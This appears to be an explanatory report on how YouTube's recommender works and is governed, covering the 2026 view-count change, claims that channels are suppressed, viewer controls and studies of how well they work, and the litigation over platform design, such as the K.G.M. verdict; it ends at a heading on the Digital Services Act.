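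Creators objected that the new count would reward clickbait and AI slop. Shah (2026), in *YouTube view metrics overhaul sparks creator backlash over clickbait*, reports that several prominent YouTubers thought the change would devalue a number that people had trusted more than other platforms' counts. *The truth about the change in YouTube view counts*, a post on the Privacy Forum mailing list, predicted "ever more automated AI Slop".

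An invented example shows how the public ranking of two videos could reverse.

| | Slop video | Documentary |
|---|---|---|
| Engaged views | 20,000 | 25,000 |
| Previews that viewers left at once | 90,000 | 10,000 |
| Old public count | 20,000 | 25,000 |
| New public count | 110,000 | 35,000 |

The slop video looks three times as popular as the documentary, although fewer people chose to watch it. Its maker gains only if someone acts on the public view count. YouTube says that its recommendations and payments have not changed, so that would have to be a sponsor or a viewer. Mustafa Aijaz of the media company SoaR told Digiday that he would now insist on seeing creators' full analytics (*The winners and losers of YouTube’s view count and monetization overhaul*, 2026).

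YouTube said it made the change for consistency and clarity. TikTok and Instagram already count views this way, and YouTube has done so for Shorts since March 2025. Some marketers welcomed a number they could compare across platforms. Digiday's *YouTube Shorts view count update wins over brands* reported that the creator Bennett Santora did not expect the Shorts change to bring more sponsorship, because informed marketers would recognise the inflation.

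Fears that the change to the view count would encourage slop therefore seem overstated. The new minimum for Shorts revenue, which YouTube announced at almost the same time, is a stronger reason for concern, because software can meet a quota more easily than an animator can. The animator Jeff Bruno called the minimum an "insane requirement to keep hitting consistently". Creators made their predictions before either change took effect, so the predictions are not evidence of what the changes did.

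YouTube has also never published how long a preview had to play to count as a view under the old rule. McNeal (2026), in *Your YouTube views are about to go up, but there's a catch*, says that a view required at least 30 seconds, while Rene Ritchie, YouTube's creator liaison, said that previews had to play for "some amount of seconds". Creators who depend on engaged views for their income still don't know exactly what counts as an engaged view.

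### Whether YouTube suppresses particular channels

Creators whose reach collapses often conclude that YouTube is suppressing them, meaning that it recommends their videos less than viewers' likely response would justify. YouTube shows creators their impressions, click-through rate, watch time and numbers of new and returning viewers, but not how the ranking model scored their videos, which other videos competed for the same place on the screen, or whether a policy lowered their position.

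| Possible cause of a fall | What the creator would typically see |
|---|---|
| Viewers tire of the subject | Fewer clicks per impression, then fewer impressions |
| The school term starts | Fewer impressions, often at the same time each year |
| A counting error | Fewer views, with steady revenue and likes |
| Better videos from competitors | Fewer impressions |
| A general change in ranking | Fewer impressions, often on many channels at once |
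| Suppression of the channel | Fewer impressions |

A fall in views can look the same whether it comes from stronger competition or from suppression by the platform. In 2016, average daily views for 49 large channels fell from almost 4.1 million in January to just over 3.7 million in November, according to figures from the tracking company SocialBlade in Fortune (2016). Some people blamed the removal of fake views by bots and others suspected a change at YouTube, but the totals were not enough to tell which explanation was right. Counting errors also occur, as in December 2018, when YouTube permanently lost two hours of viewing data (Tubefilter, 2018).

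Chance alone can also make it look as if YouTube has penalised a channel. If 100,000 channels each have a 1% chance of losing half their audience in a given month, about 1,000 will lose it even if YouTube has changed nothing. Those creators are more likely to post about it than creators whose audience doubled, and they will easily find one another. Chance doesn't explain well why many channels would lose viewers on the same day, as happened in 2025, but a loss shared by so many channels is also poor evidence that YouTube has singled anyone out.

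YouTube's reply is that "the algorithm follows the audience". It tells creators to think about what their audience likes rather than what the algorithm favours. This advice is sound but incomplete. The models learn from viewers' behaviour, so a channel that bores people will lose impressions. But viewers can respond only to what the recommender shows them, and YouTube's engineers decide how much each response counts. If they give more weight to recent uploads, an old video can be recommended less even though the people who see it enjoy it as much as before.

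YouTube's *Watchtime drop tips* tells creators to look for changes in their own videos, the popularity of their subject, their mix of new and returning viewers, and the season. For example, a gaming channel that still plays *Among Us* may be losing viewers to channels with newer games. This page, too, leaves changes made by YouTube out of its suggested causes.

YouTube openly reduces recommendations for some material. It has done this to borderline videos since 2019, and in October 2026 it announced a similar policy for channels that mainly repost other people's Shorts. The demotion that creators suspect therefore does happen, at least to categories of video. The evidence does not show that YouTube secretly singles out individual channels that break no policy, and a fall in views cannot prove that it does.

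YouTube could use its own records to test a creator's claim that the system is holding their channel back. It could pair videos from that channel with videos from elsewhere that its models expected the same viewers to like equally, then compare how often it recommended each. If the channel's videos were consistently recommended less often, that would show that something other than viewers' predicted response was holding the channel back. An independent auditor could run the same test without publishing any ranking weights.

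### Size, language and identity

It is hard to tell from unequal results whether a recommender treats creators unequally. Glatt argues that smaller creators face "algorithmic discrimination", and cites a 2018 finding that 3% of channels received 85% of views. But a recommender that applied the same rule to every channel could still produce such a gap. Ranking by popularity did so in a simulation by Morini and colleagues. When the feed favoured popular posts from accounts that users followed, creators who already had many connections gained the most. The researchers warn against attributing such inequality on real platforms to the recommender alone.

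Some rules openly treat channels differently by size. RedShark News reports an estimate that doubling the required watch time to 8,000 hours will cut the number of channels that qualify for the payment programme from close to 26,000 to under 13,000. Keeping a regular schedule also takes more effort for a small channel. According to Tubefilter, when YouTube began to favour watch time, media companies that had the resources to post a long video every day gained an advantage over individuals.

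Language affects a channel's reach because YouTube considers which languages a viewer watches in. A chess channel in Icelandic will reach fewer people than one in English even if the recommender serves both equally well. Detecting unequal treatment would require comparing how often YouTube recommends each channel to people who like chess and understand the channel's language.

The interviews give better evidence that a creator's identity affects the risks of being visible than that it affects ranking. In *The politics of vulnerability in the influencer economy*, Duffy, Ononye and Sawey (2024) interviewed 23 influencers and creators about the advice to "put yourself out there". Being visible carries particular risks for women and marginalised groups, so a million impressions can expose one creator to much more harm than another. Bishop's vloggers also felt pressure to be conventionally feminine.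 To prove that the ranking itself disadvantages a group, researchers would need to compare videos that similar viewers value equally, and outsiders lack the data to do this.

### What creators can do about it

Analytics are the most useful remedy so far. In 2025, creators used them to establish that only views on computers had fallen, and in July of that year YouTube began to separate new, casual and regular viewers. But creators still have to infer why their channel's numbers changed.

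Appeals work best against a specific decision, such as removing a video's advertisements or closing a channel. Constantin reported that some people who make their own videos without showing their faces feel penalised by the campaign against AI slop, and appeals could help them. But a creator whose impressions have fallen has no specific decision to appeal, and may never learn whether anyone made one.

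A creator liaison can answer questions quickly and pass complaints to engineers. Ritchie did both when creators objected to the automatic enhancement of their Shorts, but he works for the company and can tell creators only what it chooses to disclose. The September 2025 statement came roughly a month after the views disappeared, and its link to a form for reviewing policy decisions did not work.

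A 2019 European Union regulation on platforms and their business users requires platforms to describe the main parameters that determine ranking and why those matter more than others, but not to reveal their algorithms. A general description helps creators plan, but YouTube's help page already lists watch history, clicks, likes and surveys, and nobody could use that list to explain why one channel lost, say, 40% of its impressions in March.

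A dated public log of ranking changes and counting faults would come closer to answering the complaint. Without revealing its ranking weights, YouTube could report that it had begun to favour newer Shorts on a certain day, or that it was missing views from people with ad blockers. Publishing more detail would help some people game the system, and with hundreds of small launches a year, most entries would mean little to any one channel. The log could be limited to changes that moved many channels' impressions by more than, say, 10%. Creators would depend just as much on the recommender, but they would waste less time rebuilding channels that had nothing wrong with them.

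## What control viewers have over recommendations

Viewers have several ways to influence what the recommender shows them, though creators can't adjust how it treats their videos. How much control viewers have depends on what "control" means. Suppose a man has given up sports betting and wants betting clips out of his feed. Control could mean that the app gives him a button to reject a clip, or that pressing the button brings him fewer betting clips than he would otherwise see. It could also mean that he can get the feed he wants, perhaps with plenty of football and no betting, which may not be possible even if the button works.

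### The controls and what they change

| Control | What changes for the recommender |
|---|---|
| "Not interested" (YouTube, TikTok) | It receives a negative response to one video |
| "Don't recommend channel" (YouTube) | It receives an instruction to leave out one channel |
| Dislike (YouTube) | It receives a negative rating of one video |
| Deleting a video from the watch history (YouTube) | It loses the evidence of one past view |
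| Pausing the history (YouTube) | New views no longer enter the history |
| Keyword filter (TikTok) | It leaves out videos that match certain words, but the viewer's record stays the same |
| Refreshing the feed (TikTok) | It starts again, much as it would for a new account |
| Switching off autoplay (YouTube) | It ranks as before, but records fewer views that nobody chose |
| Setting the Shorts limit to zero (YouTube, supervised teenagers) | It collects no new behaviour from the Shorts feed |
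| Feed without profiling | It ranks without using the viewer's past behaviour |
| Custom feed (YouTube) | It receives a written description of what the viewer wants |

European Union law requires the largest platforms to offer a feed that isn't based on profiling. The table omits timers and break reminders because they interrupt viewing without changing what the system recommends.

Most feedback buttons are useful only after an unwanted video has appeared, and some are hard to find. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues point out in *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026) that TikTok's "Not interested" button is in the share menu or behind a long press on the video. Superbloom's *Dark patterns in user controls*, a usability review made with the Mozilla Foundation, argues that many of YouTube's apparent controls are dark patterns, meaning designs that serve the business at the user's expense.

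### The videos people regretted

Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, ran two large volunteer studies of YouTube. For the first, *YouTube Regrets* (2021), 37,380 people installed a browser extension that let them report videos they regretted watching. Between July 2020 and May 2021, 1,662 of them sent 3,362 reports.

Recommendations had led to 71% of the videos that Mozilla's volunteers reported, but this figure means little by itself because recommendations may account for about that share of all viewing. A more useful finding is that volunteers were 40% more likely to report a recommended video than one they had searched for. In 43.3% of the cases where Mozilla could see what the volunteer had watched beforehand, the reported video was unrelated. One person who mostly watched wilderness survival videos kept getting recommendations for extreme right-wing channels.

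Mozilla found that viewers rarely reported regretting a video, with 11 regrets per 10,000 videos watched in countries where English is the main language and 17.5 elsewhere. Research assistants from the University of Exeter reviewed a third of the reports and judged that about 12% of the videos should not be on YouTube or should not be recommended. Most regrets were therefore about videos that a platform could reasonably recommend to somebody else, which is a good argument for giving viewers their own controls.

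Mozilla acknowledges that its volunteers may not be typical viewers and that each decided what counted as a regret. The study also didn't test whether the volunteers could have stopped the unwanted videos.

### Mozilla's test of the buttons

*Does This Button Work?* (Ricks and McCrosky, 2022) reports an experiment with 22,722 volunteers, run between December 2021 and June 2022. Volunteers were randomly assigned to six groups. For five of them, a browser extension added a "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube's recommendations. In four of these groups, pressing the button sent YouTube a signal, which differed by group: a dislike, "not interested", "don't recommend channel" or a request to remove the video from the watch history. In the fifth group the button did nothing, and the sixth group had no button.

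The researchers then looked at what YouTube recommended after each rejection and counted a recommendation as bad if it resembled a video the person had rejected. According to Mozilla's *Quantitative study*, research assistants compared 44,434 pairs of videos by hand, and a language model estimated the similarity of the rest of the 163 million pairs.

Of the video pairs that people assessed, 39% were bad in the group with the dummy button and 22% in the group that blocked channels, according to figures in Tubefilter. Blocking channels therefore prevented about 43% of bad recommendations ((39 − 22)/39). Removing a video from the history prevented 29%, disliking it 12% and "not interested" 11%. The 39% is a share of video pairs, although Tubefilter describes it as a share of participants. It doesn't apply to an ordinary feed, because Mozilla drew these results from "high-risk" pairs, which were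 more likely than most to be similar.

One volunteer removed a video called "A Grandma Ate Cookie Dough For Lunch Every Week" from their history. A week later, YouTube recommended a video about a dad who ate 25 packs of silica gel, and it kept recommending similar medical stories for three months.

YouTube objected that Mozilla had misunderstood the controls, which act on a particular video or channel, not a whole topic, according to TechRadar's *Study suggests YouTube's dislike button isn't doing what you want*. This is a fair criticism of the measure. If someone blocks one channel of medical stories and YouTube suggests another, the button has worked as designed, but Mozilla counts a failure. Mozilla itself concedes that a single press perhaps shouldn't remove a topic permanently. But YouTube's reply also means that someone tired of medical stories had no button to reject the whole topic.

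### What later tests found

Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, tested the same buttons in August 2022 with 140 automated accounts. Each account watched 40 videos on one topic, such as the alt-right or the American political left, and then used a single method 40 times to try to remove that topic from its recommendations.

| Control | Unwanted recommendations prevented (Mozilla) | Average fall in the topic's share of the home page (Liu and colleagues) |
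|---|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% | 49% |
| Remove from history | 29% | 77% |
| Dislike a recommended video | 12% | 30% |
| Not interested | 11% | 88% |

The two experiments measured different things, so their results for "not interested" need not conflict. Mozilla's participants who rejected anything did so about five times on average, and could keep watching similar videos. The automated accounts pressed the button whenever the topic appeared and watched nothing else. Mozilla also recorded the suggestions beside a playing video, where Liu, Wu and Resnick found no significant effect from any button. Mozilla's figures therefore better indicate what an ordinary viewer got in 2022, while the other column shows what a very persistent viewer could achieve on the home page.

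Results from the automated accounts also support YouTube's description of channel blocking. Blocked channels almost vanished from the home page, but other channels on the same topic still filled 16–24% of the page.

Kaplan and colleagues ran automated accounts in TikTok's mobile app and copied their viewing histories, so that they could test different behaviour on identical accounts. After an account had shown an interest in sports betting, betting videos made up 44.5% of its next 200 videos, compared with 1.5% for an account that skipped everything. In a first test with cooking videos, cooking made up 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching them, 16% for those that skipped them and 4.75% for those that marked them "Not interested". The last figure was statistically indistinguishable from the share shown to an account with no known interest in cooking.

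The researchers then repeated the experiment five times for each of three topics. In ten of the 15 runs, the button reduced recommendations of the topic more than skipping did. When the accounts began watching the topic again, it returned in 11 runs for those that had skipped it for 200 videos and in five runs for those that had used the button.

This helps someone who has rediscovered cooking, but it may also bring betting clips back to the man who gave up betting, just when he is least able to resist them. The recommender can't directly tell these cases apart, though a platform could ask viewers whether a rejection is meant to be permanent. The accounts in the study watched every video they came across on the topic, so the study doesn't show that a single lapse would bring the topic back.

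YouTube's buttons still do the same things. A guide YouTube published in March 2026 lists "Not interested", channel blocking and deleting history, according to PPC Land's *YouTube lets viewers build their own feed with a text prompt*. But the models that use these signals have changed, and no one seems to have published a repeat of either YouTube experiment on the current system, so the 2022 percentages may be well out of date. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) found that results from such audits are hard to reproduce and stay valid only for a short time.

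### Asking for a feed in ordinary language

Viewers can reject a video by pressing a button, but the button doesn't let them explain why. They might prefer to write, "Show me football, but nothing about betting." *CTRL-Rec* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to add such requests to an ordinary recommender and reports tests of it on films.

CTRL-Rec adds one term to a recommender's usual weighted sum of predictions:

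New score = ordinary score + *w* × *v*

Here *v* estimates how well the item fits the request, and *w* is the weight the platform gives to requests. A large language model could estimate *v* directly, but it would have to process every item again for each new request, which is impractical with billions of videos. Instead, two smaller models were trained to imitate a language model's judgements on 220,000 simulated examples. One turns the request into a list of numbers, and the other does the same for each item. Multiplying the two lists position by position and adding the results gives *v*.

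Suppose a request for calm history programmes becomes (0.9, 0.1). A documentary has the numbers (0.8, 0.2), so its *v* is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. A shouting match has (0.1, 0.9), so its *v* is 0.18. If the documentary's ordinary score is 0.4 and the shouting match's is 0.7, the shouting match ranks first when *w* is zero, and the documentary overtakes it once *w* passes about 0.54. The platform still decides how much the viewer's request counts, unless it lets viewers set *w*. In their experiments, Carroll and colleagues combined the items' positions in the two rankings instead of the raw scores, because this worked better.

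The system can prepare the items' numbers in advance, so each new request needs only one pass through a language model and some multiplication. With ten million items and 1,000 simultaneous requests, the researchers estimate that this would be at least 100 million times more efficient than having a language model judge each item. The method is also efficient enough to use when gathering candidates, so a request can bring in items that the ordinary system would never have passed to the ranking stage.

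Nineteen users of Letterboxd, a film-rating site, spent eight minutes using the system and another eight using only genre and decade filters. They rated both on a seven-point scale.

| Measure | With written requests | Filters only |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of expressing preferences | 6.2 | 3.2 |
| Ease of control | 5.4 | 4.4 |
| Satisfaction with recommendations | 5.7 | 4.9 |
| Effort | 3.6 | 3.4 |
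| Recommended films already seen | 5% | 15% |
| Recommended films liked | 16% | 14% |

The differences in effort and in films liked were not statistically significant. The paper reports that the system did not reduce engagement, but it counted engagement as marking a film as interesting during a short task. A platform would want to know the effect on watch time over months. The participants were also film enthusiasts, some of them personal contacts of the researchers, and choosing a film for the evening is more deliberate than scrolling through Shorts.

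The system can't yet handle requests about the feed as a whole, such as one for half comedy and half news. It also depends on having something suitable to recommend. A request for films with a green ogre produced two *Shrek* films, then *Kung Fu Panda*, which has no ogre.

### YouTube's custom feeds

In November 2025, YouTube began testing a feature that lets viewers type requests for what they want to see. At first, a prompt changed the viewer's existing home page, according to Social Media Today. In the wider test of May 2026, a prompt created a separate feed, which the viewer opened from a button next to "Home". YouTube gives the example "Help me unwind after work with guided meditations under 10 minutes."

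YouTube announced custom feeds as a full feature in September, for phones, the web and televisions in the United States (Keverenge, 2026, *YouTube is finally giving you more control over what shows up*), and the rollout began in October. Viewers can save three feeds, or eight if they pay for Premium, and a feed expires after 30 days without use (Rijo, 2026, *YouTube lifts custom feed limit to 3, or 8 for Premium members*). The feature works only in English and for signed-in viewers aged 13 or over. They must also have their search history switched on (EconoTimes, 2026, *YouTube Adds Custom Feeds as It Updates Mobile Home Navigation*), so people who paused it for privacy have to turn it back on to use custom feeds.

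Custom feeds are the first control in the table that lets YouTube viewers describe what they want before an unwanted video appears. But the ordinary home page remains, and views from a custom feed enter the watch history and may influence what the home page recommends. Someone who sets up a feed of bedtime meditations might start seeing meditation videos on the home page at other times of day.

YouTube says it is monitoring the effect on views, watch time and revenue. It has not published evidence on whether people get what they ask for, and one early user complained of irrelevant suggestions. Outsiders could check this fairly easily for some requests. If someone asks for meditations under ten minutes, for example, a researcher could count how many of the suggested videos are that short.

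### Whether the feed is the viewer's choice

A platform can argue, with some justification, that viewers choose their feed when they could change their recommendations and don't. Many people probably leave the controls alone because they like what they see, and not wanting to spend time on settings is also reasonable. People also used Facebook and Instagram less when given mostly chronological feeds, which suggests that many prefer a feed ranked for them.

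The argument requires viewers to know about the controls, though, and many don't. Liu, Wu and Resnick surveyed 300 American adults and adjusted the results to match YouTube's adult audience by age and sex. About 94% knew of the dislike button, but only 56% knew of "Not interested" and 35% of "Don't recommend channel". The dislike button, though the best known, was one of the least effective in both experiments. Of those who knew of "Not interested" and had received unwanted recommendations, 83% had used it to remove them, so not knowing about the controls seems to be a bigger obstacle than not caring to use them.

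Viewers also need to be able to tell whether a control works. In Mozilla's survey, 39.3% of respondents felt the controls had made no difference, according to DataEthics' *Investigation shows that YouTube's user controls are ineffective*. A small effect is hard to notice in a feed that changes every day, and people who see no result have little reason to keep using the controls.

People rarely reject recommendations, even when they have a prominent button for doing so. In Mozilla's experiment, 27% of the volunteers rejected at least one video, although about a sixth of them had no extra button to press. The volunteers made roughly one rejection for every 19,000 recommendations. Perhaps they minded very few of the other videos, but with so little explicit feedback, the recommender has to rely almost entirely on what people watch.

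Defaults are the most serious problem for the argument. Netflix subscribers could always switch off autoplay, yet when researchers had them do so in the 2024 trial, they watched less. YouTube expected switching autoplay on for everyone to increase watch time, which would make little sense if viewers readily changed the setting. A default can therefore affect how much people watch even if they have never formed a view about it.

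Every platform needs default settings, so a default alone does not prove manipulation. YouTube could test how well its autoplay default matches what viewers want by asking a random group of new viewers to choose on or off, with neither preselected. If 60% chose "off" but only 5% of other new viewers ever switched autoplay off, more than half of those other viewers would be using a setting they would have rejected if asked.

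## Legal responsibility for the design of recommendations

When a feed harms someone, a court may have to decide whether the platform is responsible, even if the viewer could have changed the settings. Suppose a 14-year-old girl stays up until two in the morning while autoplay shows her one diet video after another, and she later develops an eating disorder. Her lawyers could blame the videos made by other people, the platform's choice to recommend them to her, or a product that kept starting new ones late into the night.

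Under American law, a platform is rarely liable for other people's videos, and the Constitution may protect its choice of what to recommend. But in March 2026, a Los Angeles jury held Meta and YouTube liable for harm from the design of their platforms.

### Section 230 and other people's videos

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, stops courts from treating a platform as the "publisher or speaker" of material someone else provided. If a YouTube video libels a dentist, the dentist can sue the person who uploaded it, but not YouTube. The dentist could sue a newspaper for printing the same words in a reader's letter.

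Section 230 is older than YouTube, so judges have had to decide whether recommending a video is part of publishing it. In *Force v. Facebook* (2019), victims of Hamas attacks and their families argued that Facebook's algorithms had brought the group's posts to sympathetic readers. A federal appeals court in New York held that recommending is part of publishing, because publishers arrange other people's material for an audience. Another appeals court reached a similar result in *M.P. v. Meta* (2025), a case about the gunman who attacked a church in Charleston.

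Other appeals courts have let claims go ahead. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the court let parents whose sons had died in a high-speed crash sue over a Snapchat filter that displayed the user's speed, because their complaint was about Snap's own product and didn't depend on what anyone had posted. *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024) concerned a ten-year-old girl who died after TikTok's feed showed her a video of a choking challenge. The court treated the recommendation as TikTok's own speech, which Section 230 doesn't cover.

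In *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023), the family of a student who died in the 2015 Paris attacks said that YouTube had recommended Islamic State videos. The Supreme Court sent the case back without deciding whether Section 230 protects such recommendations, because it thought the family's claim would probably fail anyway.

### The First Amendment defence

Platforms also argue that choosing what to recommend is speech, which the First Amendment protects from government interference. According to the Congressional Research Service's *First Amendment Challenges to Regulation of Social Media* (2026), American policymakers worry both about the spread of objectionable content and about platforms' power to restrict speech. Florida and Texas acted on the second worry by passing laws that limited platforms' ability to remove or demote posts.

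In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which concerned Florida and Texas laws restricting content moderation, the Supreme Court's majority said that a platform makes expressive choices when it applies its own standards to a feed, as a newspaper editor does. But the majority said it was not dealing with feeds whose algorithms "respond solely to how users act online".

YouTube seems to rank videos in both ways. Demoting flat-earth videos that some viewers like is close to editing, but ranking by predicted watch time is closer to the kind of feed the majority did not rule on. YouTube's claim that "the algorithm follows the audience" may reassure creators, but it would not help the company claim an editor's rights.

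Critics find it inconsistent for platforms to argue that videos are other people's speech when someone is hurt, but that the feed is the company's own expression when a state tries to regulate it. Platforms can reply that a bookshop chooses its stock without writing the books, and that a law could sensibly protect that choice while also shielding the shop from liability for what the books say. The court in *Anderson* rejected this kind of reasoning, while *Force* supports it.

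### How K.G.M.'s case reached a jury

Kaley G.M., whose viewing figures YouTube's lawyers used in its defence, accused the companies of negligent design and failure to warn. To prove negligence, she had to show that the companies had failed to take reasonable care and that this failure was a substantial factor in harming her. Her lawyers challenged features such as autoplay, endless feeds and notifications rather than particular videos.

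Google and Meta asked Judge Carolyn Kuhl of the Los Angeles Superior Court to end the case before trial. Meta argued that Section 230 applied because infinite scroll had merely led K.G.M. to watch other people's content. In the court's *Minute Order* (2025), dated 5 November, Kuhl answered that a feature can do harm by keeping someone watching, even if what they watch is harmful too. She also distinguished infinite scroll from the editing that *Moody* protects, because infinite scroll affects how people use the platform whatever the videos contain.

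The evidence against YouTube included K.G.M.'s testimony that the platform, and autoplay in particular, had contributed to her "social media addiction". YouTube's lawyer said she had denied being addicted to YouTube, which doesn't quite contradict her testimony, since one product could contribute to a wider problem. An expert witness also concluded that YouTube's features could cause harms of this kind. Google called the causes of her difficulties "undeniably complex". Kuhl agreed that they were complex and left the jury to determine them.

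The companies responded to the failure-to-warn claim by saying that no warning would have helped. Meta pointed out that K.G.M. had not read Instagram's terms of service. But her mother testified that she did not know of any danger until she saw a *60 Minutes* programme, and that she would never have given her daughter a phone had she known. An expert for K.G.M. thought warnings should be large and prominent.

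TikTok and Snap settled before the trial began, leaving Meta and YouTube as the defendants. The jury heard evidence and argument for about a month and deliberated for more than 40 hours.

### The verdict of 25 March 2026

Jurors answered yes to all seven questions on the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026) for YouTube. They found that:

- YouTube was negligent in its design or operation, and this was a substantial factor in harming K.G.M.
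- The company knew, or should have known, that the platform was likely to be dangerous to minors and that users would not realise it.
- It failed to give an adequate warning, a reasonable company would have given one, and the failure was also a substantial factor in the harm.

The jury voted 10–2 on negligence and 9–3 on damages and how to divide them, according to Daily Journal's *Punitive damages awarded after Meta, YouTube negligence verdict* (2026). Nine votes were enough. The jury also found by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard of proof, that both companies had acted with malice, oppression or fraud. This allowed it to add punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter.

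| | Meta | YouTube | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compensation | $2.1 million | $0.9 million | $3 million |
| Punitive damages | $2.1 million | $0.9 million | $3 million |
| **Total** | **$4.2 million** | **$1.8 million** | **$6 million** |

YouTube's share of the verdict equals about 21 minutes of its advertising revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The verdict was expensive mainly because thousands of similar claims were pending.

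### The June ruling and the appeals

On 9 June, Kuhl refused both companies' requests to set the verdict aside or order a new trial. Insurance Journal (2026) reported her view that Section 230 does not address design choices, and that the court had repeatedly told jurors not to consider content. According to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, she thought the jury had ample grounds to find that YouTube's design pushed engagement "to the point of creating addiction", whatever the videos were about. On such a motion, a judge decides whether the evidence could support the verdict, which is an easier test to meet than whether the jury was right.

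Meta filed a notice of appeal in July, and YouTube followed on 13 July. One of YouTube's main arguments at trial was that it isn't social media. After the verdict, its spokesman José Castañeda called YouTube "a responsibly built streaming platform" (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026, *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable*).

The label matters less than YouTube's lawyers suggested, because the jury had to decide whether the company had designed and operated its platform carefully, and even a television set can be negligently designed. But the difference could affect whether YouTube was found to have caused K.G.M.'s distress. If the distress came from comparing herself with friends or waiting for likes, a service that people use mainly like television would have contributed less to it. Shorts weaken YouTube's comparison because television has no endless feed that adjusts to each swipe, but according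 to YouTube's figures, K.G.M. hardly used them.

### Whether design can be separated from content

*Why the Feel-Good K.G.M. Social Media Verdict is Troubling* (Calvert, 2026) reports that Kuhl's instructions to the jury ruled out liability for "recommending any third-party content". Jurors could therefore hold YouTube liable for starting another video automatically, but not for its choice of video. The two are hard to separate, because autoplay works as well as it does by playing videos that the recommender predicts each person will watch. The law firm Hollingsworth LLP lists "algorithmic content amplification" among the features that K.G.M.'s lawyers attacked.

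Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, calls the distinction between content and design "illusory" in Scientific American's *What the Meta and Google verdict means for your social media feed*. He expects lawyers to describe every complaint about content as a complaint about design, which would leave little of Section 230. The article also quotes the opposing view that Congress wanted to spare platforms the burden of checking everything people post, and that a company can stop building a feature without checking any posts.

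The distinction works better for some harms than for others. If a teenager loses three hours' sleep, it makes little difference whether the videos were about football or baking, but their subject probably matters a great deal if she comes to hate her body. K.G.M.'s compensation covered anxiety, depression, self-harm and body dysmorphia, so her case included harms of the second kind.

Other critics object to the comparison with tobacco. The columnist David French argues that a social media site delivers speech, not a drug. Erwin Chemerinsky, a constitutional scholar, points out that novels and television series also use cliffhangers to keep their audiences. Trying to hold someone's attention therefore can't be unlawful in itself. But novelists don't test thousands of endings on children to find the one that keeps them awake longest, and negligence law can take account of how predictable and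 serious a harm is.

### Settlements with teenagers and schools

YouTube settled the next test case on confidential terms in June, a month before the trial was due. *Google's YouTube reaches settlement in lawsuit alleging child social media addiction* (Mion, 2026) reports that the plaintiff was a 15-year-old in Florida. *YouTube Settles Bellwether Social Media Harm Suit Ahead of California Trial* (Patton, 2026) quotes the teenager's lawyers as saying that YouTube's decision to settle before facing a jury "speaks for itself". In another case, brought by two teenagers, all four companies settled before a trial planned for November. Snap was the last to settle, according to CBS News' *Snap reaches settlement in social media addiction lawsuit ahead of trial*.

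School districts have sued separately in federal court to make the companies pay for counselling and other costs of pupils' heavy use. The first case to approach trial came from Breathitt County in Kentucky, which has fewer than 2,000 students. In May the four companies settled it for a combined $27 million. Meta paid $9 million, Snap and TikTok paid $8 million each, and YouTube paid slightly more than $2 million. Only YouTube also agreed to provide training. These sums are public because Kentucky's open records law covers the documents.

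In November, YouTube agreed in principle to a much larger settlement of around $3 billion with thousands of school districts, according to *YouTube Finalizing Multibillion-Dollar Settlement With Schools Over Social Media Addiction Claims* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by Claims Journal and based on unnamed sources. The payment equals about 25 days of YouTube's advertising revenue. The deal requires a majority of the districts to sign up and would probably take a few months to complete. It includes further safeguards for teenagers, but the report does not specify them. Google declined to comment.

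The agreement would leave thousands of individual claims against YouTube in place. It would not cover Meta, TikTok or Snap, which face trial in February 2027 in a case involving a school district in Tucson, Arizona, with about 40,000 students.

### Meta's settlement and its conditions for YouTube

In August, Meta reached a settlement that could also affect YouTube. Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion to 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, and more than $1 billion to Texas, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). It also accepted a two-hour daily limit on scrolling by teenagers. The main agreement still needed a court's approval when the California Attorney General's Office announced it in *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026).

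Fortune (2026) reported that Meta will pay roughly $5.3 billion of the money only if YouTube and TikTok adopt matching daily limits, night-time restrictions and age checks, and pay matching sums. The condition protects Meta from losing teenagers to apps without limits. It also gives the states a financial incentive to pursue YouTube and TikTok.

Time limits reduce how long a teenager can scroll, but the recommender can still maximise engagement until the time runs out. The privacy group EPIC made the related objection that the settlement does not deal with the data practices behind the harm.

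### What verdicts and settlements show about causation

In a civil trial, jurors need only think a claim is more likely true than false. If they were 55% sure that YouTube's design had contributed to K.G.M.'s harm, they should have found for her on that point, though most scientists would consider a question unresolved at that level of confidence. A company can also be liable if its conduct was a substantial factor among several (Thomson Reuters, 2026). Jurors could therefore accept that K.G.M.'s home life had harmed her and still find both companies liable.

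The jury assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to YouTube, but it did not estimate that YouTube had caused 30% of the plaintiff's illness. The form on which jurors divided responsibility listed only the two companies, and their shares had to add up to 100%. Jurors could not assign a share to her family, bullying, TikTok or Snapchat.

A verdict about one person can't show how often a design harms people. Even if the jury was right about K.G.M., autoplay might harm one teenager in ten or one in 10,000. The verdict does show that 10 of 12 people who heard both sides found her account convincing. The jurors also heard testimony from company executives and were shown internal documents that most researchers never see.

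Settlements reveal less, because a company can have good reasons to pay for claims it expects to win. Suppose a company faces 5,000 claims and expects to lose 30% of them, paying $1.8 million for each loss. Its expected loss is 5,000 × 0.3 × $1.8 million, or $2.7 billion, before legal fees. Settling for that amount would make sense even though the company expects to win 70% of the cases. A company may also settle to keep its executives off the witness stand. If the settlement is confidential, evidence that would have come out at trial may stay private.

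### Rules that apply before anyone sues

Legislators can regulate a recommender without waiting for someone to prove an injury. The main examples differ in how much they change the ranking.

| Rule | What it requires of the ranking | Whom it protects |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act (European Union) | The platform must explain its main criteria. The largest platforms must also assess and reduce risks, and offer a version without profiling | Users of all ages |
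| Addictive-feed laws (California and New York) | No ranking based on a user's personal data without a parent's consent | People under 18 |
| Minimum age (Australia) | No direct requirement, but the platform must try to prevent children from holding accounts | People under 16 |

### The European Union's Digital Services Act

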